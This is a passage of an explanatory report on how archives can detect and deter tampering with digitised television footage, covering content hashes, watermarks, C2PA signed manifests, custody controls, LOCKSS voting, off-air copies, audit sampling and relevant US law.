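So far the forger has made an ordinary edit and hoped that it stays under the threshold. A forger who knows how a content hash works can instead design the edit to stay under it. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) deals with evasion attacks, in which an attacker makes small changes to a copy so that it no longer matches its original, for example to repost banned pictures. A forger in an archive needs the opposite, an altered picture that still matches the genuine one.

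Kazempourradi and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on still images, with full knowledge of each hash. Changes of at most two brightness levels per pixel, which viewers cannot see, hid every test picture from the neural networks that find copies. Making an unrelated picture match a chosen target took slightly larger changes. Changes of at most four levels worked for 60 per cent of pictures against SSCD and 87 per cent against another leading network. A version of the 1989 frame without the person is already much closer to its target than an unrelated photograph is, so it should be easier to disguise.

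PDQ, an older type of hash without a neural network, resisted much better. Even plainly visible changes of 16 levels produced a false match for only 6 per cent of pictures. But PDQ found none of the originals after a crop to the middle 70 per cent of the width and height. Several video hashes in the same benchmark typically failed after a crop that kept 90 per cent, which could be a problem for an archive that trims ragged edges from its broadcast copies.

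Neither ARCHANGEL paper reports an attack of this kind. An insider could attempt one, because the archive stores the networks next to the video.

Other researchers embed an invisible watermark in the picture, which an edit disturbs. *Unifying Watermarking via Dimension-Aware Mapping* (2026) shows that watermarks can locate the altered parts of a video, including after compression and after someone has dropped or inserted frames. *VideoShield* (2025) gives every frame of an AI-generated video its own pattern, so that software can work out which frames someone has moved, added or removed. An archive could watermark its access copies in a similar way, but it should leave the master unmarked because a watermark changes the pixels.

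A watermark that survives compression does not necessarily protect the picture around it. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (Yang and Liu, 2026) hides a complete digital signature in a video's colour information. Anyone with the public key can check it without a neural network or an internet connection. The method produced a valid signature for 993 of 1,000 clips. Among clips that passed an extra robustness test when signed, every signature survived another round of H.264 compression, and 97.4 per cent survived shrinking to half size.

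However, the signature covers a hidden message, not the pixels. If a forger removed the person from a small part of the frame, enough of the watermark might remain for the footage to pass the check. An attacker might also copy the watermark onto footage that the signer has never seen. Yang and Liu tried linking the message to features of the picture, but only on a small scale, and they leave open whether an attacker could find a way around the link.

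Content hashes are more useful for finding recordings than for certifying them. Suppose a 20-second clip of the 1989 programme appears online, compressed and unlabelled. The archive can use a content hash to find the right programme among 400,000, then compare the clip with the master frame by frame to see whether anyone is missing. Simmons and Winograd recommend a similar second step for broadcast news. If a posted clip fails its cryptographic check, the platform can fetch the broadcaster's reference copy and compare the two automatically. This comparison is needed because a harmless trim fails the cryptographic check just as a forgery does.

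## Signing released copies with C2PA

Someone who finds the 20-second clip online cannot compare it with the master, because the master never leaves the archive's storage. But before releasing it, the archive can attach a signed record of where the clip came from, which the viewer's software can check. The leading standard for these records, now at version 2.4, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body under the Linux Foundation. C2PA calls the record a manifest, and apps show it to the public as Content Credentials.

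### The parts of a manifest

In the technical specification by C2PA (2026), a manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature.

An assertion is a statement about the file, such as its title or the camera that recorded it. Archives mainly need two types. "Actions" list what people or software did to the file, such as trimming it, and "ingredients" identify the earlier files that went into it. The specification also separates assertions the signer makes from those the software gathers from elsewhere. This is useful for old footage because an archive knows firsthand that it trimmed a clip in 2026 but has only the station's log for the broadcast date.

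The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each. The signer's software then signs the claim, so changing an assertion afterwards breaks the signature. A time-stamp authority can confirm when the signature existed, as it can for the hash of a master.

To find out who signed, the viewer's software looks at the signer's certificate, in which an issuing company links a public key to a name. C2PA publishes a trust list of the issuers it accepts, and a second list for time-stamp authorities. The explainer that C2PA publishes with version 2.4 distinguishes three results of a check:

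- **Well-formed** means that the manifest follows the required structure.
- **Valid** means that the signature and hashes match, so nobody has changed the manifest since someone signed it.
- **Trusted** means that the certificate also comes from an issuer on a trust list.

The software separately checks whether the manifest belongs to the file it came with. If a forger signs a doctored clip with a home-made certificate in the archive's name, the manifest can be valid, because nobody has changed it since, but it will not be trusted.

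Even a trusted manifest may not identify the archive that released a clip. C2PA's trust list covers certificates for hardware and software, and the core standard does not deal with the identity of people or organisations, so viewers might learn only that an approved product signed the clip. To identify itself, the archive needs an extension to the standard. C2PA's explainer gives the Creator Assertions Working Group's identity assertion as an example.

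### Tying the manifest to the video

A hard binding ties the manifest to the exact data through a cryptographic hash. In an MP4 file, the hash leaves out the part of the file that holds the manifest, since a manifest cannot contain a hash of itself. For longer videos, the software can build a Merkle tree like the one in a transparency log, which lets a player check each chunk as it arrives. If the clip is split into ten two-second chunks and the person appears from the seventh second to the thirteenth, removing the person causes at least four chunks to fail the check.

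Live television needs a different approach because the broadcaster cannot hash the whole programme until it ends. C2PA version 2.3 added two methods. In the first, the broadcaster puts a manifest into every segment of the stream. In the second, a manifest authenticates a temporary "session" key, which the broadcaster's equipment uses to sign a short record for each segment. For a 30-minute bulletin with six-second segments, the first method needs 300 manifests, while the second can use one manifest and 300 short records.

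An archive should sign its access copies but not the master. Embedding a manifest changes the file, so the master would no longer match the SHA-256 hash in the public log. Embedding may not be possible anyway, because the formats that version 2.3 of the C2PA specification lists for it include the MP4 family and AVI but not Matroska, which many archives use for their masters. The standard also allows a manifest in a separate file, but for the master this would add little to the hash and time-stamp that the archive has already published.

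A hard binding fails when someone transcodes the clip, and a manifest is easy to lose. The standard therefore adds soft bindings, which use an invisible watermark or a content hash to find the manifest. The archive keeps a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If someone posts the clip without its manifest, software can read the identifier in the watermark, look it up and fetch the copy. C2PA calls credentials that can be recovered this way "durable".

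### A manifest for the 1989 clip

Suppose the archive releases the clip on 14 September 2026, and that it runs from 11 minutes 53 seconds into the programme to 12 minutes 13 seconds. Put into words, the manifest might contain the following:

| Part | Content | What a viewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The archive's name | The certificate behind the name |
| Description | Evening news, 1989, with the broadcast date from the station's log | Nothing, without the archive's papers |
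| Ingredient | The preservation master, its SHA-256 hash and its entry in the public log | That the log contains this hash |
| Actions | Opened the master, kept frames 17,825 to 18,324, transcoded them to H.264 and added a watermark, with the software and time for each step | Nothing directly |
| Archive's statement | The list of actions is complete, and no AI was involved | Nothing directly |
| Hard binding | Hashes of the finished clip | Whether anyone has changed the clip since its release |
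| Soft binding | The watermark's identifier | Whether the clip contains this watermark |
| Signature and time-stamp | Signed on 14 September 2026 | Whether the signer was on the trust list |

The archive has to add the watermark before it computes the hard binding, or the hashes will not match. FADGI's draft maps most of these entries to PREMIS fields, so an archive that already records its digitisation and editing steps can generate much of the manifest from its database. FADGI also advises archives to decide in advance which record takes precedence if the embedded manifest and the database differ.

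The third column shows how much the viewer has to trust the archive. The master's hash is in the log, but the viewer cannot tell whether the clip came from that file. As C2PA's explainer notes, a manifest does not usually include the ingredient's data, so nobody can verify the ingredient from the clip alone. Someone with access to the master has to compare its pictures with the clip's.

The manifest also covers only a small part of the recording's history. A camera that signs footage as it records can link a file to a particular device and moment, but the archive signed this file in 2026, 37 years after the broadcast. Its signature can show which file the archive held then. It cannot show what happened in front of the camera, or to the tape in those 37 years.

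Within those limits, the record can be kept when the clip is used in other works. If a documentary maker edits the clip with software that supports C2PA, the software checks the clip, records the result, and includes the clip's manifest in the film's own credentials, where the clip is listed as an ingredient. Viewers of the film could then trace those 20 seconds back to the archive, but they would have to trust the film-maker's software to have checked the clip.

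### Who signs footage today

Broadcasters have started by signing new material. France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, has signed its daily news bulletins since September 2025. CBC/Radio-Canada has also adopted Content Credentials, and the BBC has tried out cameras that sign footage as they record it. This doesn't protect a broadcast from 1989, but it will help future archivists. If France Télévisions keeps the signed files, its archive will have a baseline from the week of broadcast, which the archive in our example could never obtain. It will have to keep the original files, because converting them breaks the hard bindings.

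Northwestern University Libraries offer a more relevant example for archives, because they attach credentials to digitised images of older items. Each credential lists the host institution, terms of use, title, date of the original and original format, so that someone who finds a picture outside the library's website can see where it came from and where to learn more. However, the credentials are for still images, not video, and their fields describe the item rather than what the library did to the file.

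A working group at the Library of Congress has been studying the standard since January 2025 with colleagues from government, libraries, archives and museums. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray) presents 14 questions that the group collected from potential users, including how C2PA could "certify" that copies released online are accurate and complete, and how it could link copies to the authentic original. The 1989 clip raises the same two questions, but the group was still collecting questions, not reporting on a working system. Its goals for 2026 were to raise awareness, work together on uses and send feedback to C2PA (C2PA for G+LAM, 2026).

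The group's main publication so far is Murray and Sternfeld's February 2026 white paper, which the Library of Congress presents on its site as a product of the group. Murray and Sternfeld see C2PA as an extension of existing archival practice and expect it to be most useful when copies leave the archive. A repository could, for example, sign a statement that a file is an access copy, or that it used AI on the file under a documented policy. They acknowledge that C2PA does not prevent anyone from altering the source material.

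These projects don't yet include a large collection of old television. The number of signed bulletins measures adoption, not how many viewers open the credentials or whether doing so helps them recognise a doctored clip.

### When the manifest goes missing

FADGI's draft describes the removal of metadata as the most common form of tampering. This is often unintentional. For example, the manifest is lost when a social media platform re-encodes an upload or a viewer takes a screenshot. FADGI notes that a missing manifest is not in itself a sign that the content is fake.

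In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, examined how well watermarks can repair this. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a secure online service creates and signs the file, adds a watermark and a content hash, and stores all three so that each leads to the others. Of the 60 combinations of results they listed for a later check, only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the service had signed. In these 20, either the manifest is still attached and its hash matches the file, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches.

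If someone deletes the 1989 clip's manifest but leaves the video data alone, the watermark leads back to a manifest whose hash still matches, and the check succeeds. If the clip loses its manifest because a platform transcodes it, the watermark may survive, but the hash no longer matches. A forger's edit could produce the same result. Young and colleagues recommend not showing such uncertain results to the general public, or at least separating them clearly from reliable ones.

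Even then, the recovered manifest identifies the archive and the frames, so a journalist knows whom to ask and archive staff know which frames to compare. A content hash can do the same if the watermark is gone, though Young and colleagues recommend that people review the matches.

Young and colleagues suggest that platforms let users download the complete manifest, and that platforms explore adding a new one when they transform an upload. The platform's manifest could list the archive's clip as an ingredient and the transcoding as an action. Viewers would then have an unbroken record, provided they trust the platform to report everything it did.

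Young and colleagues expect that people may also become more sceptical of unsigned media as signed media becomes common. Nearly everything that archives released before 2025 is unsigned, and they can't recall copies that have been circulating for decades. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials, but adds that nobody should judge a file purely by whether it has them.

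### Valid signatures on false footage

If an insider puts the version without the person into the export system, the software trims and transcodes it, then signs it with the archive's key. The viewer sees a trusted manifest with the archive's name, and every check succeeds. The insider can also cite the log entry for the genuine master.

The list of actions can also omit the edit. C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that provenance is not always complete. If someone crops a picture with a tool that does not support the standard and then signs the result with one that does, the signer "implicitly attests" to the crop. The same would apply to removing a person from the picture. Version 2.3 recommends that signers declare whether their list of actions is complete, but a dishonest signer can falsely declare that it is.

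The high-confidence cases identified by Young and colleagues do not solve this problem, because they depend on an honest operator. Cloud services have many layers of protection, but Young and colleagues consider it most important that the administrators are motivated to run them properly and can be trusted to do so. In an insider attack, that trust is misplaced. The archive can restrict who may use its signing key, but a director who can order a change to the master can usually order a signature as well.

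If an archive signs an altered clip, the signature can be used as evidence against it. The archive cannot plausibly deny releasing the clip unless it admits that it lost control of its signing key. If it also enters the hash of every released manifest in its public log, outsiders can see what it has signed and ask to compare any clip with the master. Someone with an old VHS recording could then show a journalist both the tape and the archive's signed, altered version.

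A thief with the archive's key can do what the insider did. FADGI warns that the resulting manifests pass the usual checks until someone revokes the certificate. An attacker may not need to copy the key. According to Young and colleagues, most computers can stop a program from extracting a key but are much less able to stop an unauthorised program from using it. Anyone with administrator rights can also replace the signing software. Phones are easier to secure because they can keep apps separate and report whether the expected software is running.

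A flaw in a legitimate product can produce misleading signatures even if nobody steals a key. In 2025 Nikon withdrew certificates for its authenticity service after one of its cameras signed images that it should not have. The camera's multiple-exposure mode let users bring in a picture from a camera without the signing function and get a signed image. Nikon was right to withdraw the certificates, but doing so also removed evidence that genuine photographs were authentic. If an archive signs every release with a single key, one mistake could likewise cast doubt on thousands of genuine clips.

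### Real footage with an AI label

Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. Someone who wants to discredit the genuine 1989 clip could proceed as follows:

1. The attacker opens the clip in an AI editing tool and makes a trivial change, such as filling in a scratch on the studio desk.
2. The tool adds a manifest and a watermark that correctly record the use of AI.
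3. The attacker posts the result, and the platform labels it as AI-generated or AI-modified.
4. Viewers conclude that AI put the person into the picture.

Every signature in this attack is genuine and the label is accurate, but the label misleads viewers because it does not show what the AI changed. Young and colleagues propose showing the edited region and, where possible, a small picture of the original. Viewers could then see that the AI had changed part of the desk and left the person alone. A forger might still edit close to the person's face to make the result look suspicious, so showing the edited region will not settle every dispute.

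A forger can also make a synthetic version of the programme appear authentic. They remove the AI tool's manifest and watermark, then sign the file with a stolen certificate and an assertion that a camera recorded it. The file fails validation only if someone has noticed the theft and updated the trust list. A claim that a modern camera directly recorded footage from 1989 would be obviously false, so the forger would more likely imitate an archive's manifest and claim to have digitised a tape.

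A third method needs no signature. Ordinary metadata, such as the recording date in a photo file, is easy to edit, so someone can present an old disaster as current news. If a platform displays this date beside signed information, viewers may trust both equally. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms distinguish ordinary metadata from signed information.

These are worked scenarios, and the study did not measure how many people each one would deceive. The first seems the most likely to cause problems for archives, because it requires only a copy of the clip and an AI editing tool. It also gives an archive a reason to sign its genuine copy early, since an earlier time-stamp shows that the clip already included the person before the attacker added the AI label.

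### The case for signing anyway

In a comment on Potter and colleagues' article, a reader warned the Library of Congress not to promise more than C2PA can deliver, arguing that attackers can alter its metadata and forge its watermarks, and that simpler and more robust methods exist. The Library replied that the study group was exploring both benefits and risks, and that C2PA was one option among several. That answer is reasonable for a study group but does not help an archive decide whether to use C2PA.

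C2PA's defence is that critics often expect the standard to do something it was never meant to do. Its explainer says that provenance alone cannot show whether content is true, and that credentials complement fact-checking and other methods. This answers the complaint that a signed recording may be misleading. It is a less convincing answer to the problem of false assertions about the file itself, since viewers will often take a trusted badge to mean that those assertions are true as well.

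Defenders also point to progress on security. C2PA launched a programme in 2025 that tests products and certificate issuers, and version 2.3 allows certificates to reflect how secure the signing device is. Young and colleagues consider this important because it lets platforms treat a signature from a poorly protected computer with more caution. In January 2026, however, there was still no guidance on how to display these security levels, and viewers cannot benefit from them until platforms show them.

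The standard is free to use and, according to C2PA (2025), relies on established technologies such as the X.509 certificates that also secure websites. Small archives can therefore use open-source software instead of buying a complete system. Most of the cost comes from other needs, such as the staff training, changes to existing systems and long-term maintenance that Murray and Sternfeld mention. They also warn that an archive could lose control over verification and migration if a vendor manages its credentials and none of its own staff understand how they work.

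A detailed manifest could also compromise privacy by identifying the technician who handled a recording, or the place where a witness gave an interview. Murray and Sternfeld recommend deciding beforehand which details to publish and which to keep internal. For most releases, the archive's name and the role of "digitisation operator" should be enough.

FADGI allows archives that do not need outside trust services to extend their PREMIS records instead of using C2PA. Archives that do adopt a standard should plan how to move the data if that standard fails. An archive whose users all visit its own website gains little from signing each clip, because the site can provide the same information. Signing is most useful to a broadcaster or state archive whose clips often circulate elsewhere. Such an institution can begin with the recordings that people are most likely to dispute and leave the rest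 until the system has proved manageable.

Signing gives these archives real protection against outsiders. Without the key, a forger who removes the person from a signed clip has to release it with no credentials, with broken ones or under another name. Insiders are still a threat, and the public log and the comparison with the master are more important than the signature in guarding against them.

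### Labelling laws in December 2026

Laws on labelling AI content mostly apply to companies that supply AI systems and do not require archives to sign genuine footage. In its draft, FADGI nevertheless tells archives to take into account Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and the California AI Transparency Act.

The EU law requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect. Young and colleagues give August 2026 as the starting date and put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, changed some of the law's other dates, so providers of older systems should check whether it gives them more time.

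Article 50 can also apply to an archive that uses someone else's AI system, because such users have to disclose deepfakes. The Act defines these as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The 1989 clip needs no label if the archive has only digitised and trimmed it. If the archive animates a photograph of the newsroom to look like real footage, it probably has to disclose this. Reducing noise is unlikely to make the clip a deepfake, but sharpening a face with AI could be borderline.

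California's duties arrive in stages, which Young and colleagues summarise:

| From | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI systems | Add hidden disclosures to AI content, offer visible ones and provide a detection tool |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect and display provenance data, and keep it where technically feasible |
| January 2027 | Sites that host generative AI systems | Stop knowingly offering systems that do not add the required disclosures |
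| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Let users add provenance data to what they record |

Only the first of these duties applies in December 2026. It covers AI systems with more than a million monthly users, so it does not apply to an ordinary archive. The duty on platforms may help archives more, because it should make platforms less likely to strip manifests from uploaded clips. But it could also spread unreliable information. Young and colleagues worry that platforms will display any metadata in a widely used format, including kinds that anyone can edit.

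They also object that the California law requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", although only to the extent technically feasible. Beginners can remove visible marks, and skilled attackers can remove even the best invisible ones. A forger who runs an open model may never add a mark at all. An archive therefore cannot treat the absence of an AI label as evidence that footage is genuine.

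Future laws could affect archives more directly. Some recent bills would require state agencies to attach provenance data to all the media they publish. A state archive would then have to sign everything it publishes, including an altered programme released on a minister's orders.

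## Custody rules that limit what an insider can do

Four people inside the archive could remove the person from the 1989 programme: an editor who prepares footage for release, an administrator who runs the storage, the officer who controls the signing key, and the director. They have different powers, so a rule that stops one may not stop another.

### The editor

Editors need to open masters but not to change them, so the archive can give them read-only access and let only a separate import system write masters. Anyone who wants to replace a master files a request, which a colleague in another department approves or rejects. Auditors call this separation of duties, because nobody can both make a change and approve it.

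Approval by a second person works only if that person checks the new file as well as the paperwork. If the colleague reads only a request that says "replacing damaged file", an altered version can enter the archive. The colleague should compare the new file's frame hashes with the old list. The hashes will match only if the repair is genuine. This is also much quicker than watching the replacements in full, which would take 50 hours for a hundred half-hour programmes.

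The editor could also leave the master alone and alter a clip before its release. To prevent this, software run by another department can compare each finished clip with the master before the archive signs it. An editor working with a colleague can still get around these rules, but the colleague might reveal the alteration.

### The storage administrator

Someone who controls the disks can bypass the permissions in the archive's software. Write-once storage is meant to prevent this by refusing to overwrite or delete a file until a date the archive sets when it stores the file. It restrains an administrator only if nobody can lift this lock early, and some systems let specially authorised staff do so.

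Even a strict lock on a file does not protect the catalogue. An administrator can store the altered programme as a new file and point the catalogue entry to it, leaving the genuine master intact but unused. Archives also replace their storage every few years, and an administrator who runs the move can copy the altered version to the new system and scrap the old system. Both methods fail if someone checks the file that users receive against a hash kept elsewhere.

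Locking a file doesn't prevent it from decaying. In *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting*, Maniatis, Roussopoulos and colleagues considered write-once media at least as unreliable as disks. In their own network, the recordable CDs that held the software caused the vast majority of errors. The paper is more than 20 years old, and few archives would now choose those media, but a locked file still needs other copies.

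Access logs are more useful if another body keeps them. If the storage system sends a university a record of every write as it happens, the administrator cannot delete those records later. Switching off the feed leaves a gap, which the university will notice if it expects a message every minute. The log shows which account wrote to a master, but not who was using the account or what changed in the picture. Someone at the university therefore has to match the writes with approved requests and ask about any that don't match.

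The archive can also put different people in charge of each copy, as the NDSA recommends. This separation does not work if one supplier can reach all the sites through a remote maintenance account.

### The holder of the signing key

A hardware security module is a device that makes signatures internally and does not release the key, so an officer cannot take a copy of the key home or use it after leaving the job. The module does not stop an authorised user from submitting an altered clip.

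The archive can set the device to require any two of three officers, so that no officer can sign alone and work can continue if one is ill. But the officers usually see only a file name and a hash, so like the colleague who reads only the paperwork, they can't tell whether the clip itself has been altered. The archive is safer if the device accepts only clips that have passed the comparison with the master.

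Many such devices also count their signatures. If the counter stands at 1,204 and the public log lists 1,203 released clips, someone has signed a file without logging it.

Maniatis and colleagues argued against relying on any long-lived key, because secrets tend to leak over time and recovering from a leak is extraordinarily difficult. They designed a system whose secrets need to last only a few hours. An archive that releases clips almost certainly needs a signing key, but it can avoid making the safety of its masters depend on that key.

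### The director

A director can instruct both approvers, appoint a new administrator and call the change a correction. The rules above still slow the director down and force more people to take part. If nobody can lift a lock for ten years, the director has to order a second collection and move users to it, which is hard to do quietly.

Maniatis and colleagues designed their preservation system to work slowly, reasoning that such a system exists to prevent change and that any change it does need is never urgent. An archive could similarly require itself to notify its partner institutions 90 days before replacing any master, and to include the frame lists of the old and new versions. The director could ignore this rule, but a partner that later found a replaced master it had not been notified about would know that something was wrong.

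None of this helps if the partners have nothing to compare. The strongest control against a director is a copy that the director cannot access.

### Comparing copies by vote

LOCKSS, short for "Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", began at Stanford as a way for libraries to preserve electronic journals. Each library keeps its own copy, and the libraries' computers regularly compare these copies. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* stresses that no participant controls all the copies.

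CLOCKSS, a closed network that uses the software, documented the procedure in about 2014. Applied to the 1989 programme, it would work like this:

1. One institution's computer picks a random sample of the others and sends each a new random number.
2. Each of them adds a random number of its own, hashes both numbers together with its copy of the programme, and returns the result as its vote.
3. The first computer repeats the calculation for each vote, using its own copy, and compares the results.
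4. If its copy disagrees with the consensus, it fetches a copy from a member of the majority and checks that one too.

Because of the random numbers, a hash saved from an earlier year would give the wrong answer, so everyone has to read the file again. CLOCKSS had 12 computers and checked each copy about once every 100 days, so on average it checked some copy of a given item about every eight days.

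A close vote is more alarming than a lopsided one because disk errors damage one copy at a time, whereas an attacker who wants to change the record has to alter many copies in the same way. With the settings Maniatis and colleagues used in their simulations, a ten-vote poll counted as a landslide if it had no more than three dissenters. Anything closer raised an alarm for people to investigate.

One simulation modelled 1,000 libraries and an attacker with unlimited computing power. When a software flaw gave the attacker 30 per cent of the libraries at the start, a reader who picked a library at random had a 30 per cent chance of getting a bad copy. About two more years of attack raised this to 34 per cent at worst. About a fifth of the simulated attacks went undetected for ten years, but those damaged only 5 per cent of the honest libraries' copies.

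These results are encouraging, but a television archive will not find 1,000 partners. In a network of 12, four dishonest or badly protected members already make up a third. The simulated attackers were also strangers to the publisher, whereas here the publisher is the suspect. That calls for some changes to the method:

- The partners need their copies early. If the archive sends out the version without the person, all 12 will vote unanimously for the forgery.
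- LOCKSS can repair a damaged file from its original source as well as from other members. The partners should turn off repairs from the archive, or it could use them to spread the altered version.
- The partners should sometimes order a copy as ordinary customers. A director could keep the genuine file to answer polls while giving the public the other one.

The cost also limits how much a network can protect. Twelve copies of a ten-petabyte collection would take up 120 petabytes. If the archive copied only the 5,000 half-hour programmes that people are most likely to dispute, at 25 gigabytes each, every partner would store 125 terabytes, or about 11 of the 12-terabyte tapes that NFSA uses.

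### Legal deposit and recordings made off air

Legal deposit laws require publishers to give a copy of their work to a designated institution. France extended its law to radio and television in 1992. A deposited copy leaves the station soon after broadcast, usually before anyone has a motive to change it, so it is good evidence for detecting later alterations by a broadcaster's director. It is less reliable for detecting alterations by a government that also controls the deposit institution.

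An off-air recording doesn't require the station's cooperation. The Vanderbilt Television News Archive in Tennessee has recorded the evening news of ABC, CBS and NBC since 5 August 1968. It added CNN in 1994, Fox News in 2004, and MSNBC and Newsmax in 2024, and it also records special coverage of events such as elections and wars. Its database has more than 1.5 million records, many of which describe single stories. According to the archive's *About the Archive*, the Library of Congress receives copies for permanent preservation. A forger would therefore have to alter copies at two institutions besides the network.

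If ABC altered an evening bulletin from 1989, a historian could expose the change by comparing ABC's version with Vanderbilt's copy. Our 1989 programme ran at 25 frames a second, the European rate, so Vanderbilt would not have a copy of it.

The Internet Archive's television collection is much broader but starts too late. Edwards (2026), who manages the organisation's infrastructure, counts 3.3 million broadcast news programmes. GDELT Project's *A Digital Twin Glimpse At The Internet Archive's TV News Archive* gives 10.9 million broadcasts (7.7 million hours) from 327 channels in more than 50 countries, recorded from 2000 onwards. The two counts probably use different definitions.

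Foreign holdings of older broadcasts from outside the United States are patchier. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois has more than four million stories from BBC Monitoring's summaries of world broadcasts between 1979 and 2015, according to its *Global News Index and Extracted Features Repository*. A summary from 1989 might record who spoke at a press conference but is unlikely to mention who sat at the back. The Petro Jacyk Resource Centre's *Russian TV Broadcasts* describes a Toronto collection of programmes recorded from Russian television between 1992 and 2005.

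An off-air recording cannot be used in a LOCKSS vote because its hash will never match the master's, so someone has to compare the pictures. Recording faults complicate the comparison. The GDELT Project's *TV News Visual Explorer* warns of missing programmes and of sound that drifts out of step with the picture. A missing minute may be a reception problem, but that would not easily explain a person missing from an otherwise identical shot.

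### Threats to the outside copies

The outside collections have their own problems. The Internet Archive holds more than 210 petabytes of unique data and grows by around 20 per cent a year. Edwards lists the price and availability of components among its main difficulties. The Archive has a full data centre in Vancouver that mirrors content from California, and it planned to open sites in the European Union and the Caribbean in 2026. Keeping copies in more than one country spreads both earthquake and legal risk, since a court order or seizure in one country would not automatically reach the other copies.

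The Internet Archive's relations with news publishers have worsened. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that publishers fear AI companies will take training data from the Archive's copies. The blocks affect web pages, not television recordings, but they remove a way to check what a station published about its own broadcast. Vanderbilt has recently received new investment for computer-based research on its collection. Legal and copyright issues still hindered access in 2018, according to Vanderbilt University's *Television News Archive*, and a comparison copy is of limited use if few people can see it.

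Outside copies have already preserved a record of material that a government department removed, though the material was text rather than video. In May 2026 the US Justice Department removed nearly all the public press releases of the federal prosecutor's office in Washington, DC. Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Labs* documents all 4,772 of them from earlier captures.

### How many files an auditor has to check

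An outside auditor can also look for changes directly, but small samples are likely to miss rare ones. If an insider has altered 50 of an archive's 500,000 files and the auditor checks *n* files at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one altered file is about 1 − (1 − *n*/500,000)^50.

| Files checked | Chance of including at least one of the 50 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 7,000 | 51% |
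| 29,000 | 95% |
| 44,000 | 99% |

A clean result from 1,000 files is therefore almost no reassurance.

The time needed to check a larger sample depends on the method. If the archive has trustworthy hashes and each file takes 25 seconds to read, 29,000 files take a little over eight days. The auditor might as well continue, since reading all 500,000 takes about 145 days. Files without an early hash take far longer, because comparing 29,000 half-hour programmes with their original tapes requires 14,500 hours of playback. If the person watching recognises only half of the alterations, the sample has to double to about 58,000.

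Auditors are much more likely to find an altered file if they guess what a forger would want to change. Suppose they list 5,000 politically sensitive programmes and check 1,000 of them. Even if only five of the 50 altered files are on the list, the chance of checking at least one of those five is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. Auditors should still draw part of the sample from the whole collection, because an insider may know which programmes they consider sensitive.

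The auditor must also choose the files and not announce the choice in advance, because an administrator with a day's warning could put the genuine master back for the inspection. Ideally, the auditor reads the files directly from storage and compares them with hashes kept outside the archive.

Many audits do not check whether records have been altered. The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA's Records Disposal Processes* (2021) examined whether the US National Archives had adequate controls over the disposal of records in its storage centres. An audit like that can find boxes that staff destroyed without approval, but it would not detect an altered recording that is still in its box.

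At auditors' request, CLOCKSS demonstrated its voting system on five simulated computers with artificial content. One computer's copy of a file was damaged, the other four outvoted that computer, and the system repaired the damaged copy. This showed that the mechanism works, but it did not check the network's real collection, which CLOCKSS considered too large for a live demonstration.

### The NDSA levels and the FADGI draft

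Archives often use published checklists to decide which protections to introduce first. The most established is *Levels of Digital Preservation*, which dates from 2013. NDSA revised it in 2019 and in March 2026, when the main addition was environmental sustainability. The checklist is a grid of four levels in five areas, which since 2019 have been storage, integrity, control, metadata and content.

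Most of the grid deals with accidents. In storage, for example, an archive starts with two complete copies in separate places and works up to at least three in regions with different disaster threats. This does not protect against an administrator who can write to every copy. The control area is more relevant. Archives first decide who may read, write, move and delete files, then log what those people do, and finally review the logs. That would help against someone who alters files, but the grid does not require an outside reviewer, so an administrator could end up reviewing their own actions.

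FADGI modelled its August 2026 draft on the NDSA levels but applies it to records of authenticity and provenance. An institution first plans what it needs, then defines how to do it, then requires everyone to do it consistently, and at the fourth level tests whether it works. The draft applies these four levels to six criteria:

| Criterion | What an archive does at the fourth level | Value against a hostile insider |
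|---|---|---|
| Awareness and engagement | Checks that the required records exist and are complete | Low, since a forger can fill in every field |
| Tamper evidence and resistance | Tests whether its checks detect changes | High against an editor, low against whoever runs the checks |
| Metadata binding and granularity | Checks that records still belong to the right files, especially after conversion | Moderate, since it can reveal a swapped file |
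| AI attribution | Checks that records of AI use are present and supported by evidence | Low, since a forger will not record the edit |
| Substantiation | Gives users enough evidence to assess its claims | High if users can compare it with outside records |
| Interoperability and sustainability | Tests whether the records survive a move to other systems | Moderate, since partners can keep exported records |

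The ratings in the last column are a judgement and not part of the draft. FADGI recommends that archives distinguish information they have verified from claims they cannot independently check, which would make tampering by an insider harder.

However, FADGI states that the fourth level "does not necessarily require external verification". Its approach is to match effort to risk, which is sensible for a small museum with local photographs. But a state broadcaster could reach the top level on all six criteria even if the people who could alter its footage ran every test. The NDSA grid focuses more on who can touch the files, and FADGI's on what evidence the archive can produce. Neither is designed to guard against a dishonest director, so an archive concerned about this threat also needs outside copies and an outside auditor.

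### What the law adds

In the United States, a custodian who "willfully and unlawfully" falsifies or destroys a public record faces up to three years in prison under section 2071 of the federal criminal code. The custodian also loses their office and may not hold another. The section covers records in a public office or deposited with a public official, so it would not normally protect a commercial station's own archive.

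Counsel Stack's *Unlawful removal, destruction of records* explains that section 3106 of title 44 also requires the head of a federal agency to notify the Archivist of the United States, who runs the National Archives, of any actual or threatened unlawful alteration or deletion of records. If the head does not act, or appears to be involved, the Archivist must ask the Attorney General to sue and must tell Congress. But the president can dismiss both the Archivist and the Attorney General, so Congress is the only one of the three that is independent of the president.

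eCFR's *Unlawful or Accidental Removal, Defacing, Alteration, or Destruction of Records* (2009) defines alteration as an "unauthorized" annotation, addition or deletion, so a dishonest director could claim to have authorised an edit. Discarding the genuine master is harder to excuse, because the same rules treat any disposal of a permanent record as unlawful. Keeping the old version whenever a new one comes in is therefore a legal safeguard as well as a technical one.

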